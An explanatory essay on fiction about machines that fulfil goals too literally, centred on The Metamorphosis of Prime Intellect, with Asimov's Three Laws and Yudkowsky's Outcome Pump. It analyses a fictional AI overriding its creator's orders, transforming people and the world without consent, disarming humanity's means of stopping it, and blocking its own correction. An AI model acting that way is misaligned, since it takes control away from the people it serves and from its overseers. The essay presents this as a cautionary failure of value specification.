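# Friendship Is Optimal, The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect and other fiction about machines that fulfil their goals literally

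## What it means for a machine to fulfil a goal too literally

Stories in which a wish comes true exactly as worded are much older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his bread turns to gold before he can eat it. In a small branch of modern science fiction, a machine takes the place of the god who granted the wish. Somebody writes down a goal, an enormously capable machine carries it out to the letter, and the result is a world that many readers would not have chosen. The two central works are Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, and *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), My Little Pony fan fiction by a writer who uses the name Iceman.

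People who study artificial intelligence call the difficulty Midas ran into value specification, the problem of stating what people want in a form a machine will act on. Literal fulfilment happens when that statement falls short and the machine achieves the goal as written but misses what its author meant or would have accepted. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider the proposal that programmers should make a machine want what humans want before it grows too capable to control. They answer that human values are complex and hard for anyone to state. They recommend starting from "ideal preference" theories, which give more weight to what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly than to what they happen to ask for.

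The usual way to make a goal exact is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent with this goal tries to make that number as large as it can. Because it is rarely certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each of the action's possible outcomes by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Anything the function leaves out has no weight in that total. If the function counts only the golden objects in Midas's palace, turning his daughter to gold raises the count by one, and the loss of his daughter is not included in the calculation.

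How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A thermostat with a badly chosen setting makes a room stuffy. The machines in these stories are superintelligences, minds that far exceed the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. They raise the number in ways that the person who wrote the function never thought to rule out.

Uploading means scanning a brain and running the person as software. The characters of *Friendship is Optimal* call it "emigrating to Equestria", the land where the ponies live. The idea was fairly exotic when Williams was writing, and Williams recalls in *Technical Background* that even in 1994 only a few futurists were suggesting that people might spend their whole lives in cyberspace. Wireheading means producing pleasure or satisfaction by acting on the mind directly, without the events that would normally cause it. The "wireheads" in Williams's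 novel have rewired themselves, and Williams says in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity* that the story implies they no longer really exist, although they still take up memory and processor time. Others would disagree, and much of the argument over both works is about whether a satisfied mind is enough.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Williams's machine runs on a short list of rules, which he borrowed from Isaac Asimov. Asimov had grown impatient with a stock plot of early science fiction, in which a scientist builds a robot and the robot destroys him, and he wanted robots with safeguards, as any other tool has. His story "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, was the first to set out all three rules together. In substance they are:

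1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders human beings give it, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as doing so conflicts with neither the First Law nor the Second.

The natural reading of the exceptions is that the rules have strict priority, meaning that any gain on a higher rule outweighs every possible gain on a lower one. A robot that followed the rules this way would disregard a thousand orders to spare one person a bruise.

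Asimov's own stories already turned on conflicts among the Laws. In "Runaround" a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium without end, because a casually worded order to fetch the selenium draws it in while an unusually strong Third Law drives it back from the danger there. (Under strict priority the robot would have gone in and taken its chances. Asimov treats the Laws in this story more like forces, which can balance.)

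The second half of the First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, gave Asimov even more trouble. In "Little Lost Robot", people work close to a source of radiation that does them no harm if they leave in time. The robots can't rely on them to leave, so they keep rushing in to save them, and the radiation ruins the robots. The makers respond by building some robots without the duty to prevent harm. But such a robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody, knowing it was able to catch the weight, and then decide to let it kill them. Williams keeps the clause in The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect, where his machine recites the First Law almost word for word.

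Asimov's robots, however, are mostly individual machines in a world that humans still run, and when one gets stuck in a loop, a clever engineer can usually talk it out. Asimov's wording and its exceptions don't specify how much a robot should do to prevent harm once it can prevent all of it.

### The mother in the burning building

The best-known argument that no short list of rules is enough is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on artificial intelligence shaped much of the discussion around these stories. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The reader uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, but has a device called an Outcome Pump.

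The device is mindless and contains a small time machine that resets time with some probability after each outcome. The user chooses which outcomes make a reset more or less likely. If an outcome would happen with probability p without the device, and the device resets time after it with probability r, the chance of ending up in that outcome is proportional to p × (1 − r). In Yudkowsky's example of a fair coin, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails changes the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

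The Pump does not take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph to let its scanners pick out the mother's body, and tells it to make a reset less likely the further she is from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air and away from the centre, which is what the user specified.

There is also an Emergency Regret Button, and the Pump is built to avoid, almost above all else, any future in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. The button looks like a safeguard a careful engineer would add, but it fails here because the designers made it depend on being pressed, and a dead user can't press it.

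Adding conditions to the wish does not help much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each condition rules out one bad way of fulfilling the wish and leaves the rest, so the user would eventually have to write down a separate verdict on every possible course of events. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular retelling of the essay, makes the same point with a cake recipe for a cook who lacks common sense. The recipe would need an endless list of exclusions, including squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

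Yudkowsky argues that people fail to see this coming because some plans are so bad that they don't come to mind. Someone who hears "get my mother out of the building" never considers blowing it up, so the wish seems safer than it is. He compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who thought only of solutions they would have used themselves and so expected that natural selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that kind of selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

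Yudkowsky then lists what the original wish left out. The user wants the mother alive, unburned and not terrified, so a fireman at the door is better than a giant purple monster that carries her off, though the monster is better than the fire. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island saves her life but separates her from everyone she knows. The user would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would still count it as a loss. The user might also have to weigh her life against that of a convicted murderer, or against every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. A person can make these judgements as they arise, but the wish contains none of them. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He grants that the full set of human judgements has a finite description, since a brain is finite, but he sees no reason to expect a short one, and he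 denies that it reduces to happiness. A genie that shared all of its user's standards would be safe, and the user would hardly need to make a wish.

Some readers have objected that the explosion does not follow from the way the device works, and the formula above partly supports them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fireman has a 1 in 100 chance of bringing the mother out to a point 30 metres from the centre, and that a gas explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 300 metres. If the chance of escaping a reset rises in proportion to distance, the explosion gains a factor of ten over the rescue, but the rescue is still a thousand times likelier. If it rises with the fifth power of distance, the explosion becomes ten times likelier than the rescue. So a mild wish mostly produces ordinary outcomes, and the danger grows with how strongly the device favours distance. The objection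 seems right about the example, but it is less reassuring about the machines in the stories, because an agent that maximises a utility function pursues its goal as hard as it can, and a superintelligence can make unlikely things happen.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people had been citing it as a prediction that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He calls that a misrepresentation. His point concerns how much information human values contain, and therefore how much must go into a machine's goals, not what a machine can predict or understand. The distinction matters in the fiction, where the machines understand people extremely well and still act on the goal they have.

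### Neither hatred nor indifference

Fiction has plenty of machines that hate their makers, as in the plot Asimov was tired of, but writers on AI risk more often worry about indifferent ones. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose utility function counts paperclips. It kills people without ill will, because their bodies contain atoms it can use and its goal gives it no reason to stop.

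The Outcome Pump is close to this second kind. It tracks only the mother's position, and nobody who saw the wreckage would say it had done its job in any sense that matters.

The machines of Williams and Iceman are different because their goals are about people. A machine that must let no human come to harm has to watch every human all the time, and one that must satisfy human values has to find out what each person values. These machines answer questions, cure the sick and keep people company. Most of the characters they look after are alive and healthy, and many say they are content. To call that a failure, a reader needs some standard other than the characters' own reports. The standard could be what whoever set the goal intended, but that person can be wrong about what is good for everybody else. It could also be what the characters would have said beforehand, but people often come to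 value things they once refused. A sceptic can reply that the machine helped shape the people whose contentment is supposed to vindicate it, with wireheading as the extreme case.

Readers can agree on every event in the plot and still disagree about whether the machine failed, which hardly happens with the thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling devices, lists *Friendship Is Optimal* as a cosmic horror story and notes in the same entry that readers sometimes miss the warning because the world the machine provides looks like a utopia.

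### The two main works

Williams was a programmer living in New Orleans when he wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994. He released it free online in 2002 or, according to the print edition's blurb, in January 2003. Williams recalls on his personal site, localroger, that its first host was Rusty Foster, the founder of the discussion site Kuro5hin. The print-on-demand publisher Lulu later issued a paperback. In the novel, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds a superintelligent machine that obeys the Three Laws, without realising how much harm it could perceive or what it might have to do to prevent that harm. Caroline is taken from her deathbed into an immortal paradise where she can have anything except a sense that her life has meaning. Williams warns on the novel's front page that it contains extreme scenes of sex and violence.

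*Friendship is Optimal* came out in November 2012 on FIMFiction, a site for My Little Pony fan fiction. Iceman had first shown drafts on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that also carries Yudkowsky's essay, and thanked the members who helped to edit it in an announcement there. The novella was too short for the 50,000-word minimum of the fan press that later wanted to print it, so the press put it into *Badge Granted*, a collection of stories by fifteen authors, as its editor explains in *Ponyfeather Publishing Release* (2021). In the story, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and a programmer named Hanna builds a superintelligence to run it. The machine, which readers call CelestAI, appears to players as the pony ruler Princess Celestia. Its one goal is to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies".

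## How the Three Laws remake the universe in The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Lawrence, the computer scientist in Williams's novel, begins by building computers that can hold a conversation. Over about ten years at a university he makes a series of them, called Intellects, and shows them to people who doubt that computers can think. Intellect 39, the portable one, has roughly the experience of a ten-year-old child. When a clergyman argues theology with it and refuses to believe that it thinks, it replies that it sometimes wonders whether people like him do.

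The chip manufacturer ChipTec then pays for a much larger machine, with ten million processors in a former warehouse, and Lawrence names it Prime Intellect. Williams assumes that each processor equals about a thousand nerve cells and that the human brain has ten billion, so the machine begins with the capacity of about one brain, although its parts run more than ten thousand times faster than nerve cells. Williams sets these events around 1988.

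### Laws in a table that the machine writes

An Intellect keeps what it has learned in a Global Association Table, a vast web of links among words, things and memories. The machine writes the table itself as it runs, so Lawrence can't read it the way a programmer reads code. A tool called the Debugger lets him pick out an entry and ask the machine what it means. Williams compares this to a neurosurgeon stimulating a single nerve cell and asking the patient what memory it brings to mind.

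The Three Laws are so entangled with this table that a copy without them would probably be unable to speak English or reason. Lawrence wants them entangled because he expects the military to come after his work. He keeps the source code to himself and relies on the table being too complicated for anyone to unpick. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it also prevents Lawrence from removing the Laws. When a military man later assumes that he can override one of the machine's decisions, Lawrence tells him that doing so would mean redoing ten years of work from scratch.

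In an early demonstration, a reporter asks Intellect 39 whether all humans are equal under the Laws. It replies that they are equal under the First Law but not under the Second, because its owner's orders take precedence over hers. If it could save only one of two people, it would choose the one likely to benefit most from its help. She then supposes that Lawrence is drowning half a mile offshore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile offshore. Intellect 39 says it would save the murderer, though it would also consider the danger he posed to others if he were likely to kill again.

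Lawrence is extremely proud of the machine's reasoning about whom to help, because he never taught any of his Intellects to reason this way. But the machine has just described a calculation that always gives the same result for the same situation, and its programming forbids it to contradict that result. Lawrence's orders carry more weight than other people's, but they can't override the calculation.

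### The sniper

The first real test comes in a television studio, when a man stands up with a .22-calibre rifle and shoots out the monitor that displays Prime Intellect's face. Lawrence leaps off the stage. Afterwards he is frightened but willing to go back. Prime Intellect tells him that it will refuse to appear on the monitor if he does. Lawrence says he'll order it to appear, and it answers, "I cannot."

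The First Law takes priority over the Second, so in one sense the machine is working as designed. But nobody knows of a second gunman, and the machine is acting only on the possibility of one. Lawrence is an adult who understands the danger and accepts it for the sake of his work. The First Law doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before the machine has to prevent it, or whether people may choose to run a risk themselves. The machine decides both questions itself, against Lawrence's wishes.

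Lawrence finds the refusal annoying and "also very good". He considers using the Debugger to remove the link between live television and snipers, which he thinks would be easy to find, but he is too proud of the machine's first independent act to suppress it. Later he meets two military men, Blake and Mitchell, and concludes that they staged the shooting to see what the machine would do. When Blake complains that such refusals could limit the software's uses, Lawrence replies, "Good."

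### Power over matter

ChipTec's managers want a product they can sell, preferably to the military, and they decide to close the project in two months. Prime Intellect finds out by listening in on a telephone call. Since Lawrence switched it on, it has been trying to understand the physics of its own chips as a low priority. Now Lawrence's job and its own existence depend on having something useful to offer the company, so it asks him for ChipTec's classified test data. Lawrence takes the file from a colleague's cabinet and holds the pages up to its camera.

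The chips depend on the Correlation Effect, a fictional quantum phenomenon that lets electronic components influence one another instantly, with nothing travelling between them. ChipTec uses it to let processors communicate faster, but Prime Intellect works out that certain patterns of activity in its own chips can examine, move or rebuild matter at any distance.

Prime Intellect works this out in less than a minute. As a test, it makes Lawrence's briefcase vanish from a table and reappear in the air above, but the briefcase falls because Prime Intellect has forgotten to hold it up. The second attempt goes better. When Mitchell bursts in, Prime Intellect puts the briefcase in his hand and then sends him to another building without asking. It tells Lawrence, "I think I will explore the nearby terrain." Lawrence thinks about this for several minutes and gives it no order.

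### The three added rules

Lawrence instead opens the Debugger and tries to change what the First Law means. He uses forced associations, which are links he puts into the table by command. Each one defines a kind of act as a violation of the First Law, so that the machine will avoid it much as it avoids injuring people.

The system grades these violations by severity. Severity one is directly causing a death, and no other violation can rank as high. Lawrence gives all his new rules severity two. He tries to make it a violation to:

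1. alter a human being's position, composition or any other characteristic without permission (accepted);
2. interpret the contents of a human being's mind in order to understand or predict what that person will do (accepted);
3. use any technology to manipulate a human being's environment without permission (rejected).

The first rule responds to what has just happened to Mitchell. The second protects people's privacy, but Lawrence doesn't seem to consider that it also rules out the most direct way of finding out what people want, so the machine has to go by what they say and do. Lawrence means the third rule, which is much broader, to cover everything the first two missed. A person's environment includes the air, the walls, the medicine in a drip and a bullet heading for somebody's chest, so a machine that obeyed this rule could do almost nothing near people without asking them first.

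The machine replies that the third rule conflicts with something the First Law already requires. Lawrence calls up the Law Potential Registers, which show how strongly each Law is driving the machine. He finds an enormous First Law compulsion, then remembers that a hospital is less than two kilometres away.

The system probably accepted the first rule, on bodies, and refused the third, on surroundings, because of when Lawrence entered them. Treating a patient alters her body at least as much as her surroundings, but Prime Intellect had probably not yet found its patient when he entered the first rule, and it had found her by the time he entered the third. If so, with a different order it might have accepted the rule on surroundings and refused the one on bodies. Williams adds a further difficulty. The words in a forced association have only the meaning that other entries in the table give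 them, and this was not always the meaning Lawrence had in mind.

### Room 108

Caroline Hubert is 106 years old and has come from Arkansas for an experimental treatment that heats tumours with microwaves. Tumours make up nearly a tenth of her body weight. According to her chart, she tolerates very large doses of morphine, but she doesn't, because her regular nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has been stealing the drug for years to trade for cocaine. While AnneMarie is out at lunch, another nurse gives Caroline the dose on the chart. Her heart stops just as Prime Intellect is reading the sign outside the hospital.

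Prime Intellect has never met anyone with anything worse than a cold. It locates people by signs such as body temperature and electrical fields, and Caroline's are so abnormal that it takes several moments to recognize the object on the bed as a human being. This matters because the First Law covers only human beings. Prime Intellect also doesn't know how a body works, so it scans AnneMarie and uses her as its model.

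Prime Intellect squeezes Caroline's heart to match the movements of AnneMarie's. When an orderly brings a machine with electrodes, it infers that the heart needs electrical activity, finds the right nerves and pumps electrons into them. It overhears that the problem is a drug, traces the drip back to the syringe and identifies the molecule from the drops left inside. It then spends three minutes removing every molecule of morphine from Caroline's body. Next it repairs her damaged DNA and the cross-linked collagen in her tissues. It also finds masses of cells that don't exist in AnneMarie, wonders whether they are "cancer", and removes them.

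Almost any doctor would be glad of these results, but the method already has two weaknesses. Caroline's pain returns when the morphine goes, and Prime Intellect, which is attending to her heart and her cells, does not yet know about the pain. It also uses another woman's body as its standard of health. After the tumours are gone, it still sees huge differences between Caroline and the people around her, and it takes them for more things wrong with her because it doesn't realise that they come from her age.

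### From one patient to everyone

By now Prime Intellect is short of capacity. It needs to study human physiology, but Caroline is too frail for it to stop monitoring her. One of its 4,612 programs only tries out new associations, most of which are useless. This program now links Prime Intellect's power over matter to its duties under the Three Laws, and concludes that Prime Intellect could fulfil them better by improving itself. Prime Intellect thus arrives at the goal of becoming more powerful, which Lawrence never gave it, while looking after one old woman.

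The building still contains crates of faulty silicon crystals from its days as a warehouse. They belong to ChipTec, but because they are in "its" building, Prime Intellect never considers that they might not be part of its project. It copies the working part of its own design into a crystal a metre long, creating a machine nearly ten times as powerful as itself. Williams explains that Prime Intellect can do this only because the crystal counts as an extension of itself, not as a second Prime Intellect.

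Prime Intellect takes nearly fifteen minutes to fill the crystal and five more to test it. It then uses the added capacity to find a medical encyclopaedia on fifteen CD-ROMs in the hospital and reads the discs where they lie. It looks up Caroline's symptoms and learns that she is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to every human being unless something stops it.

Prime Intellect can't limit itself to the patients who come in, as a doctor does, because the First Law forbids it to let any human come to harm through inaction. The law doesn't distinguish between a woman whose heart has stopped and a healthy man of thirty who will die of old age in fifty years. Once the machine can do something about ageing, leaving it alone counts as inaction, so the same law that it had that morning now applies to several billion patients.

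### The circuit breakers and the bombs

Lawrence understands what is happening before anyone else does, and he could try to stop it by tripping the circuit breakers in the basement. He isn't certain that this would kill Prime Intellect, but he thinks there is a good chance for the moment.

Lawrence can't bring himself to turn off the power. Williams calls the feeling that stops him love. Lawrence admits to himself that he built the machine more to prove that he could, and to be the equal of God, than to make the world better. He also tells himself that the Three Laws limit the risk, since they worked so well in the sniper affair. But that affair showed that the machine would put the First Law above its maker's orders, which is what now makes it hard to stop. The patient would probably have died without the machine, and that might have been a better reason to leave the power on, but he doesn't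 seem to think of her.

Lawrence goes outside and watches the pigeons. Blake and Mitchell find him on a bench and tell him to turn the machine off, and he tells them where the breakers are and wishes them luck. They have already talked to two ChipTec executives about cutting the power, and one warned that it would probably mean losing the technology for good. Judging by the times Williams gives for removing the morphine, filling the crystal and testing it, the breakers probably remain a real option for more than twenty minutes. At least five people think of them, but nobody goes down to the basement to use them. Then mirror-bright boxes the size of compact cars begin to appear in the air above the grass. The machine is multiplying its hardware, and Lawrence no longer expects the breakers to work.

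Mitchell tries to shoot Lawrence, and the gun disappears from his hand. Blake telephones for a bomber to drop a small nuclear weapon on the square, an order he can't revoke. Prime Intellect, which has projected a human body for itself, tells Lawrence there is nothing to worry about, because one of the first things it did after its expansion was to disable every nuclear weapon in the world. It scanned the planet and replaced all the radioactive isotopes with stable, relatively nontoxic atoms. Blake protests that it must have killed the crews of the nuclear submarines. But it has maintained the heat output of their reactors and corrected the submarines' buoyancy, since the new atoms are lighter.

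Prime Intellect explains that it eliminated the weapons because it could see "no positive reason" to leave them in existence, not to defend itself from Blake. That reasoning is hard to argue with for a machine that must prevent harm, and most people in 1988 might have been pleased. But the decision also removed humans' strongest means of stopping the machine, before they had tried to use it, and no human had a say in it.

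### From cures to the Change

Curing diseases and ageing would not be enough to satisfy the First Law, because healthy people still drown, fall off ladders and shoot one another. In a physical world, Prime Intellect would have to stop each of these events in time. In the Change, it replaces the physical universe with a simulation, and according to TV Tropes it does so to prevent anyone from coming to any harm. Prime Intellect computes every event in the simulation, so it can leave out the fatal ones.

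The Change depends on an assumption Williams made from the start, that the universe is a big computer. Moving a briefcase or deleting a tumour would then amount to editing a few entries in its memory, and a machine that learned to do this well enough could go on to replace the program. Williams elsewhere calls this "rewriting the operating system of the Universe". In his first outline, from 1982, people needed a couple of thousand years to get from faster-than-light communication to that stage, but he shortened the interval when he wrote the novel.

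The new universe ordinarily supplies what people are likely to notice, and doesn't have to reproduce the old one in every detail. Prime Intellect simulates light by ray tracing, a computer graphics method that calculates the paths of light rays. One character mentions that diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, is missing unless somebody asks for it. Lawrence is struck when he later finds a world that seems to be represented molecule by molecule.

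A scene from an unfinished sequel, included in Williams's *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, describes the machine's hardware at the height of its growth. A man called Josh asks where its processors are, and finds himself floating in front of a cube more than 600,000 kilometres along each edge, some twelve million light years from the Milky Way. The cube is made of about 260,000 smaller cubes, which are themselves divided in the same way, through four levels in all, down to blocks of silicon just under two metres wide. Each block is about a hundred times as intelligent as a human. Williams gives a count only for the first level, but if the other levels held as many, there would be around 5 × 10²¹ blocks. One block is enough to talk to Josh, move him around and keep him alive in space.

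### Permission, and who counts as human

Lawrence's first rule is still in force on the afternoon he writes it, and it seems to work in small matters. Prime Intellect had sent Mitchell across the campus without asking, but it sends him and Blake to the White House only after Blake requests it. However, it takes Mitchell's gun without asking, because the gun is part of his surroundings and the rule on surroundings never took effect.

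The isotopes are a more awkward case, because human bodies contain small amounts of radioactive potassium and carbon. If Prime Intellect replaced every radioactive atom on the planet, it changed the composition of everyone's body without asking. Williams may not have thought of this, but it still shows how an action that seems to concern only warheads and reactors can fall under a rule about people.

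The Change raises the same difficulty on the largest possible scale. If it only replaces people's surroundings, the machine is free to go ahead, because the rule that would have forbidden this was rejected. But a simulated person no longer has her original composition, and the first rule explicitly covers composition. If the Change counts as altering people, the decision depends on the grades of severity. Altering someone without permission is a violation of severity two, and a death can be more severe, so a machine that must minimise the worst violations has a reason to alter everyone if this keeps some of them from dying. It already made a similar choice in room 108, where it rebuilt a dying woman without her permission.

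Doctors treat unconscious patients without consent, on the assumption that most people want to live. A defender of Prime Intellect could fairly compare its treatment of Caroline's heart to this. The comparison is much weaker for the Change, because most of the people affected are awake, in no immediate danger and able to say whether they consent.

The Laws protect only humans. When the reporter at the early demonstration suggests that Intellect 39 would rather die than hurt a fly, it corrects her: "Not a fly". Intelligent beings on another planet would be equally unprotected. The First Law would give Prime Intellect no reason to preserve them when it replaced the universe, and if they might one day endanger humans, the clause about inaction would give it a reason to act against them first. Lawrence had no reason to think about aliens when he was building a machine for university demonstrations,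 and the definition of "human being" was adequate for that purpose. After the Correlation Effect, the same definition determines which living things in the universe Prime Intellect must protect.

### Williams's diagnosis

Williams later discussed what was wrong with the design, using ideas from people who had begun to plan seriously for such a machine. He says the Three Laws don't distinguish short-term goals, which belong to a particular project, from "supergoals", which define a mind's ethics and reason for existing. Prime Intellect has no ethical system above its immediate goals, which concern what people want at the moment. Williams thinks this might be adequate for a black box meant mainly to pass as human in conversation (the Turing test), but not for something with the powers of a god.

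He is just as hard on Lawrence, who doesn't seem to have much of an ethical system himself. The machine's design would have allowed Lawrence to give it a better one, and he let it get out of control when he might have stopped it.

The diagnosis fits some of the story better than the rest. Nobody asks Prime Intellect to abolish nuclear weapons or old age, so immediate human desires can't explain those decisions. They come from the First Law, which already works much like a supergoal because it overrides all the machine's other goals. But the First Law forbids harm without defining it, or specifying how much risk people may accept or what else they might value enough to put up with some danger. Adding a higher level of goals would help only if somebody could specify those things in it, which is again the problem of value specification.

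Williams also points out that even a machine this powerful can make mistakes. The falling briefcase and Caroline's returning pain are small examples from its first hour. He argues that the possible damage from a mistake grows in proportion to the machine's power, and that its ethics should therefore include rules for managing risk. Prime Intellect has no such rules, and it tests its new abilities on a briefcase, then on a dying woman, and soon afterwards on every radioactive atom on Earth.

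Williams calls Lawrence's predicament a "Second Law lock-out". Lawrence can still give orders, and his outrank everyone else's, but the machine follows an order only if it doesn't conflict with the First Law. Once Prime Intellect is keeping billions of people alive, an order to stop, or to put things back as they were, is an order to let people die. Lawrence can't get around this with the Debugger, because every forced association has to pass a component called the First Law Arbitrator, which has already rejected the rule that would have restrained the machine most. He set up this check to keep anyone from corrupting the First Law, but it also blocks attempts to correct it. Lawrence's real failure, according to Williams, is that he built a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong with it.

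## Immortal life and the ending of The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Nearly six hundred years after the Change, nobody has died for good, because the First Law makes Prime Intellect immediately revive anyone who dies. People live in a simulation they call Cyberspace. They can make private worlds, turn into animals, grow extra arms, become young again or give up their bodies entirely, and Prime Intellect makes these changes as soon as they ask. Humans now outnumber the inhabitants of four hundred alien worlds combined.

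The same Laws impose the restrictions. Nobody can die permanently, kill anyone else or have the old universe back. Lawrence can look at the machine's workings through the Debugger but can't change them, and he has spent centuries watching the figures for signs of trouble.

### The Death Jockeys

Caroline is now the thirty-seventh oldest person alive and the queen of the Death Jockeys, who die in elaborate and painful ways for sport. In the 2003 Slashdot discussion of Williams's novel, one reader compared them to players of a shooting game, who reappear every time they die.

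Prime Intellect would normally rescue a player long before she died, so the players make a contract with it. It agrees to leave them in danger until the instant of death and then restores them completely. If a player changes her mind halfway through and begs for rescue, her new order contradicts the old one. Prime Intellect keeps to the old one, but the decision is close.

Caroline used to make contracts with no time limit. She used one, along with much persuasion, to take revenge on AnneMarie, the nurse who had stolen her morphine. AnneMarie lost her mind and became one of the wireheads, who have Prime Intellect stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains and never do anything else. Since then, Death Jockeys have had to name a time limit.

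Caroline can have whatever she asks for, but she complains that none of it matters. Late in life she explains this to her daughter with the example of a tattoo. In Cyberspace a tattoo took no time, didn't have to hurt and vanished at a wish, whereas she will die with the ones she has on Earth. She also resents losing her own death, which was close when the machine found her, and dying for sport is the nearest she can get to it in Cyberspace.

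The book contains extreme sexual violence and incest, and many readers object. Sandra, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2016, thought Williams could have made the same point in other ways. A reviewer who uses the name Science and Fiction wrote there in 2025 that it would have been better as a short story about Lawrence and his machine. On Slashdot, one reader found the violence boring after the first couple of deaths. Others defend it as a picture of what people might do once nothing has consequences. William Hertling, a novelist who writes about AI, said in 2012 that the relevance of the violence is unclear for the first half of the book but becomes critical later. He is right about the contracts, which matter a great deal to the ending, but readers only need to know that the contracts exist and what happened to AnneMarie, and Williams could have told them that in far less detail.

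### Lawrence's ordeal

Lawrence lives alone on a small island at one pole of an ocean planet. For nearly two hundred years he has made visitors pass a test he calls the Task before he will talk to them. They start at the opposite pole, where most fail within hours because of the sun. They must swim to a derelict spaceship, find their way through it in the dark, repair its computer and fly it to the island. Four or five people a day accept the Task, roughly 300,000 in all, and eight have reached him. Five of the eight had come only for the puzzle, and they left after congratulating him on it.

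Caroline leaves the computer alone and spends 86 days building an outrigger canoe out of empty metal cylinders. She then rows and sails about 6,000 kilometres in 186 days. Lawrence could tell Prime Intellect to sink her, but he has offered the Task and thinks it would be cowardly to cheat.

Caroline has come to accuse him of murdering the alien civilisations. He replies that the machine acted against his wishes and that the alien worlds still exist in an inactive state. He admits that they have little chance of being restarted, and says he has tried to persuade the machine to do it and failed. Caroline finds it hard to stay angry with a tired man who already knows how badly he has failed, and she asks him to teach her how Prime Intellect works. She learns from him that her own overdose set off its expansion, and the thought nearly makes her vomit.

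### The argument that breaks the machine

For each of the Three Laws, Lawrence can display a number called the Action Potential:

Action Potential = impact under the Law of acting ÷ impact under the Law of not acting

Prime Intellect has to act when the number falls below one. Most of these numbers are very large or very small, but the number for a Death Jockey contract drops to about 1.06 when the player changes her mind. The number for the contracts fell from 1.12 to 0.99 after AnneMarie's breakdown, and the time limit raised it again.

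Lawrence then calls up the figure for reversing the Change, which is 4.6. The figure has been falling for centuries, and AnneMarie's breakdown alone took it from 37 to about 12. It falls because Prime Intellect has no fixed test for who is human. Prime Intellect knows that a human starts out in a human body, but many people gave up their bodies after the Change. Lawrence thinks it now regards a human as something that began in a human body and still has desires that Prime Intellect can satisfy. Caroline objects that this is circular, because the Laws require Prime Intellect to serve humans and it then defines humans as whatever it serves.

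A wirehead barely fits the definition of a human. If wireheads are no longer human, Prime Intellect has let them die, and the Change is responsible. As people become stranger, it also gets harder to say why the aliens don't count as human. Lawrence's old rule against reading minds makes the problem worse, because Prime Intellect can't check whether a wirehead is still a person or whether what Caroline says about herself is true.

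The contract that brought her to the island forbids it to answer her, but it can hear her. She starts talking to it while she watches the number.

| What is put to the machine | Action Potential for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| Caroline has not considered herself human since the Change, because a human needs something to work for | 3.8 |
| Some people might become human again if it were reversed, but for those like AnneMarie it is too late | 3.2 |
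| Wireheading is a black hole that nobody leaves, and the machine will have to help people into it | 2.8 |
| Given enough time, everybody will fall in | 1.4 |
| The Change will therefore cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence orders the machine to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Prime Intellect now has to reverse the Change, but Lawrence has already warned Caroline that it lacks the resources. The First Law therefore requires something the machine can't do, and the program can't resolve the conflict. When single copies of Prime Intellect failed this way before, another copy cleared the fault. But only a copy higher in the hierarchy can restart a failed one, and no copy is above the top one, which reports directly to Lawrence and takes a special interest in Caroline. Lawrence also suspects that Prime Intellect lost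 some of its error handling when it translated its own code for new hardware.

Caroline's argument depends on what happens over very long periods. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of becoming a wirehead every year, and nobody recovers. With an invented chance of one in ten thousand, about 94% of people would still be free after six hundred years, but only about one in 22,000 after a hundred thousand years. This result depends on the chance staying fixed. If it halved every century, because the people most easily tempted had already become wireheads, about 98% of people would never become wireheads.

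Prime Intellect also seems to have a less drastic remedy, which is to refuse to help people become wireheads. The First Law allows this if becoming a wirehead amounts to dying. Caroline tells Prime Intellect that it will have to obey because the people asking are human, but the First Law comes before the Second. Prime Intellect had already restricted such requests after AnneMarie, when it insisted on time limits. If it is unsure whether wireheads are dead, and that doubt is enough to make it undo the universe, the doubt should also be enough to make it turn down a request. Neither Caroline nor Lawrence raises the possibility of refusing, and the story works better as an account of a badly designed program than as a proof that the Change was wrong.

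### An empty Earth

Caroline wakes to birdsong at the bottom of a rectangular hole that was once the basement of the hospital where Prime Intellect found her. Lawrence is sitting under a tree about a kilometre away. Both are young again, and Lawrence thinks the machine lost their bodies in the collapse and grew new ones from their DNA. The buildings and nearly all metal have vanished, and there is nobody else.

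Caroline has spent centuries setting herself survival tests, so she knows how to make fire and sew with a splinter of bone. She and Lawrence walk to Arkansas over several years and raise a family there that grows into a village. She keeps as much technology from it as she can. She never shows her descendants the bow and arrow, and she smashes an old sign engraved in stone before her children can read it. Lawrence dies forty-two years after the Fall, the book's name for the collapse, and Caroline dies thirty-one years after him.

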